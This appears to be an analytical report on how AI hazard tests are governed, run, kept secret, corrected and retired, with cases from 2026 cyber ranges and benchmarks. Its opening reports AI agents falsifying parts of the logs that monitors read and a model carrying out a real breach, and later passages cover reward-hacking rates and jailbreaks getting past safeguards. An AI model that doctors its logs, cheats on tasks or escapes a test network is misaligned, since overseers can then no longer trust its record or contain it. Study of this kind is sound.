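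Staff received an alert in June and let the test continue, so more alerts would not have been enough. Under OpenAI's new rule, the teams it alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a flag is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as METR's template does for dangerous capabilities, and is probably a more important change than the monitoring itself.

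Monitors should also have more than one source of information. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified small parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Even if OpenAI is right, agents were clearly trying to falsify records and were getting better at it. The alert at the AI Security Institute came from network traffic, which an agent cannot change by editing its transcript.

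The argument for longer lists is weaker. A list was very useful for Astra because the capability was already on it. Someone could have added cooperation between agents before July, but many other familiar skills might also make hacking worse, and it would have been hard to know which to choose. Adding cooperation now would take little effort and is clearly worthwhile.

None of the three cases came from a deliberate open-ended search, but the July tests happened to resemble one because they combined capable models, hard tasks, large budgets and few refusals. They revealed far more serious behaviour than the searches based on short text tasks did. This is a good reason to try such a search deliberately, on a sealed network with simulated people, where an agent that finds a new route to its goal can't hurt anyone.

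This evidence is biased because incidents that monitoring misses are left out. Developers could estimate how many they miss by planting harmless imitations, such as an agent that leaves notes for other agents, in ordinary test runs without telling the staff on duty. They could then record how many the staff noticed, how long it took and how often anyone stopped the run.

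## Who keeps the tests, who sees them and how they are updated

After building a test for a new capability, testers have to decide who may see it. If they publish it, outsiders can run it and check it for mistakes. But developers train models on text from the internet, so the answers may end up in a later model's training data, a problem called contamination. Publishing can also help people who want to cause harm, for example by putting expert answers about toxic chemicals in one place. Keeping the test secret avoids both problems, but then only the organisation that keeps it can find its errors.

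Contamination can change a result even when only part of a test has leaked. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *a* of the others right, then:

score = c + (1 − c)a

A model that would otherwise score 40% on a test scores 55% if it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the higher score could cause a false alarm. In a test of safeguards, memorisation is more likely to hide a real weakness, because a developer could train a model to refuse the published questions and make it look safer than it is.

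Three current projects handle this trade-off differently. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) creates a secret test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, publishes the results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the questions private. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, a public database where anyone can contribute results in a common format.

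| | Executive Order 14409 | Frontier Hazard Tracker | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the questions | The government | Gray Swan | Depends on the test |
| Who sees the results | The government, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Everyone | Everyone |
| How an outsider could find an error | No route stated | Report a suspicious result to Gray Swan | Compare results from different testers |

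### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

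The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The final text rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

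On 3 August, Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reported that the administration had finalised the tests. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) cites a White House official who said that the framework had met its deadline, but this doesn't show that anyone was using it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operational.

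The administration has kept more secret than the order requires. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the benchmarking process and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the voluntary framework. The White House withheld the framework anyway. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it.

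Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials told companies to submit models as close to ready for launch as possible.

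Both reported choices leave gaps. One excludes models with downloadable weights, which a developer cannot withdraw after release. These include the Chinese models that, according to Fortune, worry Washington most. The other is to test a model when it is nearly finished, which gives a realistic result but comes too late to prevent harm during development. An internal research model carried out most of the July breach of Hugging Face, and a review just before launch would not have caught it.

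There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. A realistic test might also contain unfixed software flaws. But she objects that the criteria and results are secret too. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and she expects that freedom of information requests will not reach the benchmark.

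In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that officials could publish the rules and keep the tests classified. US export controls worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy wants officials to state which types of capability trigger a review, how long a review can last, what outcomes are possible and how a developer can appeal.

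The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing. A company can read a key length from its own design, but hacking ability has no comparable number, so a published description of the threshold would still need interpretation. Publishing an exact score would also let developers aim just below it. These are reasons to describe the threshold publicly without giving the exact score, but neither applies to deadlines or appeals.

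The most serious criticism of the arrangement is that the NSA director both helps set the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside experts are in a position to catch errors. The NSA may also have a conflict of interest, because it could benefit from a low threshold. It wants to use advanced models in its own work, and a "covered" designation leads to a request for early access.

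The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would be an improvement, but the centres would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, because they have contracts with its parent department, the Department of Defense.

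Companies can decline the program but not the label, according to Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to give access, leaving gaps in coverage, and that attackers may target the sensitive information about models that the government collects.

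The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies have little real choice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events are good evidence that the government can pressure developers, but they happened before the framework was complete, so they show little about how officials use the benchmark.

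Public criticism continued into the autumn. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the lack of disclosure, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published. The immediate problem for customers is that a government review would give them little to compare. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) notes that they will not know which tests officials ran or what counted as a pass.

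The main civilian testing body, the US standards centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also became less open. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let the centre publish where possible. The centre's public reports had already identified security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

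CAISI's independence later came into question too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings, while others think the change could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

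A separate voluntary accord between the administration and six companies may provide some outside checking. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. These auditors would examine the companies, so they might not be able to check the government's benchmark.

### Public results with private questions

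In early December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes the benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes the scores and its methods. It keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Readers can report errors and see a log of changes.

Gray Swan gets new attacks from public competitions, in which people try to make anonymous models misbehave. It has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, so the overall success rate understates what a skilled attacker can do. A steady supply of new attacks makes it easier to replace private questions that have leaked.

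The tracker's headline scores mostly measure safeguards and behaviour, not raw capability. Its chemical and biological scores give the chance that a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
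| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A model could get a low safeguard score because it refuses well or because it knows too little to help, so the table does not show that Astra is less capable of causing harm. With its safeguards disabled, Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The tracker would be useful to someone choosing a model for a public chatbot, but a government worried about stolen weights would need a test with the model's safeguards disabled.

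Coverage is also uneven. Gray Swan had safeguard scores for 54 models but reward hacking scores for only 20. Its four catastrophic risk areas are chemical risks, biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and do not include cyberattacks.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI, also has private questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic requests that could have a good or bad purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

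Scale also looked at whether models recognised the risk. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem measures knowledge more directly than Gray Swan's safeguard scores do, but it does not measure uplift, which Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study. Outsiders also have to trust Scale's account of the questions, and the company hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

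Testing a closed model can expose private questions, because the tester usually sends them to the developer's computers and the developer could keep them. Agreements not to store or train on the questions reduce this risk. Testers can also ask for a copy of the model to run on a machine they control, though developers may refuse because the weights are valuable. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, launched a testbed that evaluates models on data kept apart from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

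### A shared record of results

Every Eval Ever addresses a different problem, which is that testers report results in incompatible ways. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere lead the project. Each record has four parts:

- who produced the result and how
- which model they tested and how they reached it
- the settings they used
- what the score means

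Contributors can add the model's answer to each question. They can also leave fields blank, which shows what a tester has not disclosed.

According to IBM Research, the database has about 230,000 results and covers roughly 2,200 benchmarks, many of them variations on popular ones. Scores on supposedly identical tests sometimes differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Hugging Face researchers traced conflicting scores for the same Llama model to differences in the software that ran and graded the test. On a test for a dangerous capability, a difference of 20 points could easily move a model across a threshold.

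The database also shows how little testers usually report. Model providers named the service that ran the model only 2% of the time. They gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, less than a quarter of the time. Someone trying to repeat a test without these details would have to guess them.

For a registry, the most useful feature is that contributors cannot delete or quietly overwrite a record. If two testers disagree, both results stay visible. This would make it harder for a developer to replace an embarrassing result with a better one. The project's researchers also repeated some tests from a well-known leaderboard. Most of their results matched the leaderboard's, and they found mistakes in the procedure where the results differed.

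The format works best for text tests of a single model and only partly supports tests with several agents. A registry of dangerous capabilities would also need to record the token budget, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. It would not need to include the test questions. A government could publish its score for a model in this format and leave sensitive fields blank, and readers could still see whether other testers got a different result.

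### Finding errors in a test

Audits of two general benchmarks suggest that errors are common even in well-known tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flaws affected at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored 84% or less. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

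When Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, it addressed errors in 42% of them. Most of the problems are unpublished, so the update is evidence that private tests can contain many errors. Expert authorship alone is not a good reason to assume that a classified benchmark has far fewer.

These error rates do not apply directly to tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, because different people wrote those tests in different ways. Safety testers can still use the same method. OpenAI examined the problems that models failed, and a safety tester should do the same to find flaws that make a test miss a dangerous capability. To find contamination, a tester should examine the problems that models solved.

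A chemistry test like DualChem could have wrong answers in its key, as FrontierMath did. If, hypothetically, 10% of DualChem's official answers were wrong and the best model never matched a wrong one, its score of 67% would mean that it had answered about 74% of the sound questions correctly. The faulty key would make the model look safer than it was.

Developers also have less reason to report such errors in a safety test. A developer is likely to complain if a coding benchmark rejects a correct answer, because the model loses points, but the same error in a test for dangerous chemistry makes the model look safer. Testers should therefore pay someone to look for errors that lower scores instead of waiting for complaints.

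A cyber range has a clearer measure of success than a set of questions, but its network can be faulty. In the Zero Energy range, models had to recover a password hash (a scrambled form of a password) from a protected part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in a router's settings let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections because they worked poorly in the simulation.

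Both flaws made the network easier to attack than it should have been. The results are still strong evidence of hacking skill, because the models also had to devise new techniques and build their own tools. But they are weaker evidence that a model could break in from outside. Readers can make this distinction only because the AI Security Institute disclosed the flaws, which it could do without publishing a guide to attacking the network.

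The impossible tasks in ExploitGym showed that faulty tasks can be dangerous as well as misleading. Testers should check that each task can be solved before giving it to agents that are good at finding ways around obstacles.

### When models outgrow a test

Even a test without errors becomes less useful when most new models pass it. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin said that its agents, with additional training and human expertise, surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI hacking tests, so Slater has a commercial reason to dismiss the free ones, but the AI Security Institute's experience supports his point.

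Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute has built a series of harder ranges since it tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" in April 2026, and that Zero Energy is the hardest so far. By the start of December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so success rates there can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Testers can get more use out of a range by measuring the effort a model needs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution, even though the two models had the same success rate. Cost also matters to an attacker, but prices change, so testers should record tokens and time as well.

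Slater wants new tests to include longer attacks in more realistic environments, and to measure cost as well. Axios describes several attempts to build harder tests, including one by the testing company Irregular that covers gaining extra privileges and reaching a restricted network. More realistic tests take longer to build. They also need stronger containment, because a model that can pass them may also be able to break out of the test environment.

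Testers can stop using a saturated test to measure frontier models but keep it as a cheap first screen for smaller ones, as in two-stage testing. They should retire it completely if contamination or errors make even its low scores untrustworthy.

When testers change a test, they should give it a new version number and keep the old results. Booz Allen Hamilton did something similar when it tested new models for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its report ranking AI models by hacking ability. It left the original report unchanged and added a dated supplement with the revised rankings, so readers can see what the company believed at the time and what it changed later.

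Scores from different versions of a test are not directly comparable. If a model's score rises because Epoch AI corrected a mathematics problem, the model has not improved. To distinguish changes in the test from changes in the models, testers need to run some older models on the new version. The AI Security Institute did this with the Zero Energy range, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Without that result, readers could reasonably have wondered whether the range was easy.

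Retesting older models can be fairly cheap compared with building a range. At $400 a run, ten runs for each of ten models would cost $40,000. Keeping those models available may be harder, because developers eventually withdraw them. A testing agreement could require developers to keep a few available to trusted testers. Without them, the registry would have no fixed basis for comparing one version of a test with the next.

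### What would settle the dispute over secrecy

The disagreement about secrecy is partly about facts that researchers could measure. They could start with the error rate of secret tests. Suppose reviewers with security clearance examined 100 randomly chosen tasks from the government's benchmark. If they found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 3%. If they found errors in 40, the case for regular outside review would be very strong. The reviewers could publish the number of errors without describing any task.

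Researchers could measure contamination by writing 600 harmless questions, publishing a random half, and testing each new model on both the public and private halves. With 300 questions in each half, a gap of more than about eight percentage points would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. If no such gap appeared after two years, testers would have less reason to keep ordinary questions secret. If one appeared within months, that would support Gray Swan's approach.

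Measuring how much a published test helps an attacker is harder. One option is a trial in which two groups attempt a safe stand-in for a harmful task, and only one group has the test materials. The amount of help probably differs by field. Publishing a retired cyber range may do little harm once defenders have fixed the flaws in it, but a correct answer about making a toxin could remain dangerous for decades. Apollo's proposal to protect findings more strictly the closer they are to severe danger suits this difference well.

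None of these experiments would show how much power the NSA should have. But officials could make the agency's decisions easier to judge if, as De Mooy suggests, they published yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. If independent testers later found dangerous cyber capabilities in several models that the government had cleared, outsiders would have evidence that the reviews had missed them, even without seeing the benchmark.

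The existing evidence supports keeping current test questions private because contamination is a problem, but it doesn't justify secrecy about review rules such as deadlines and appeals procedures. Knowing those rules can't raise a model's score.
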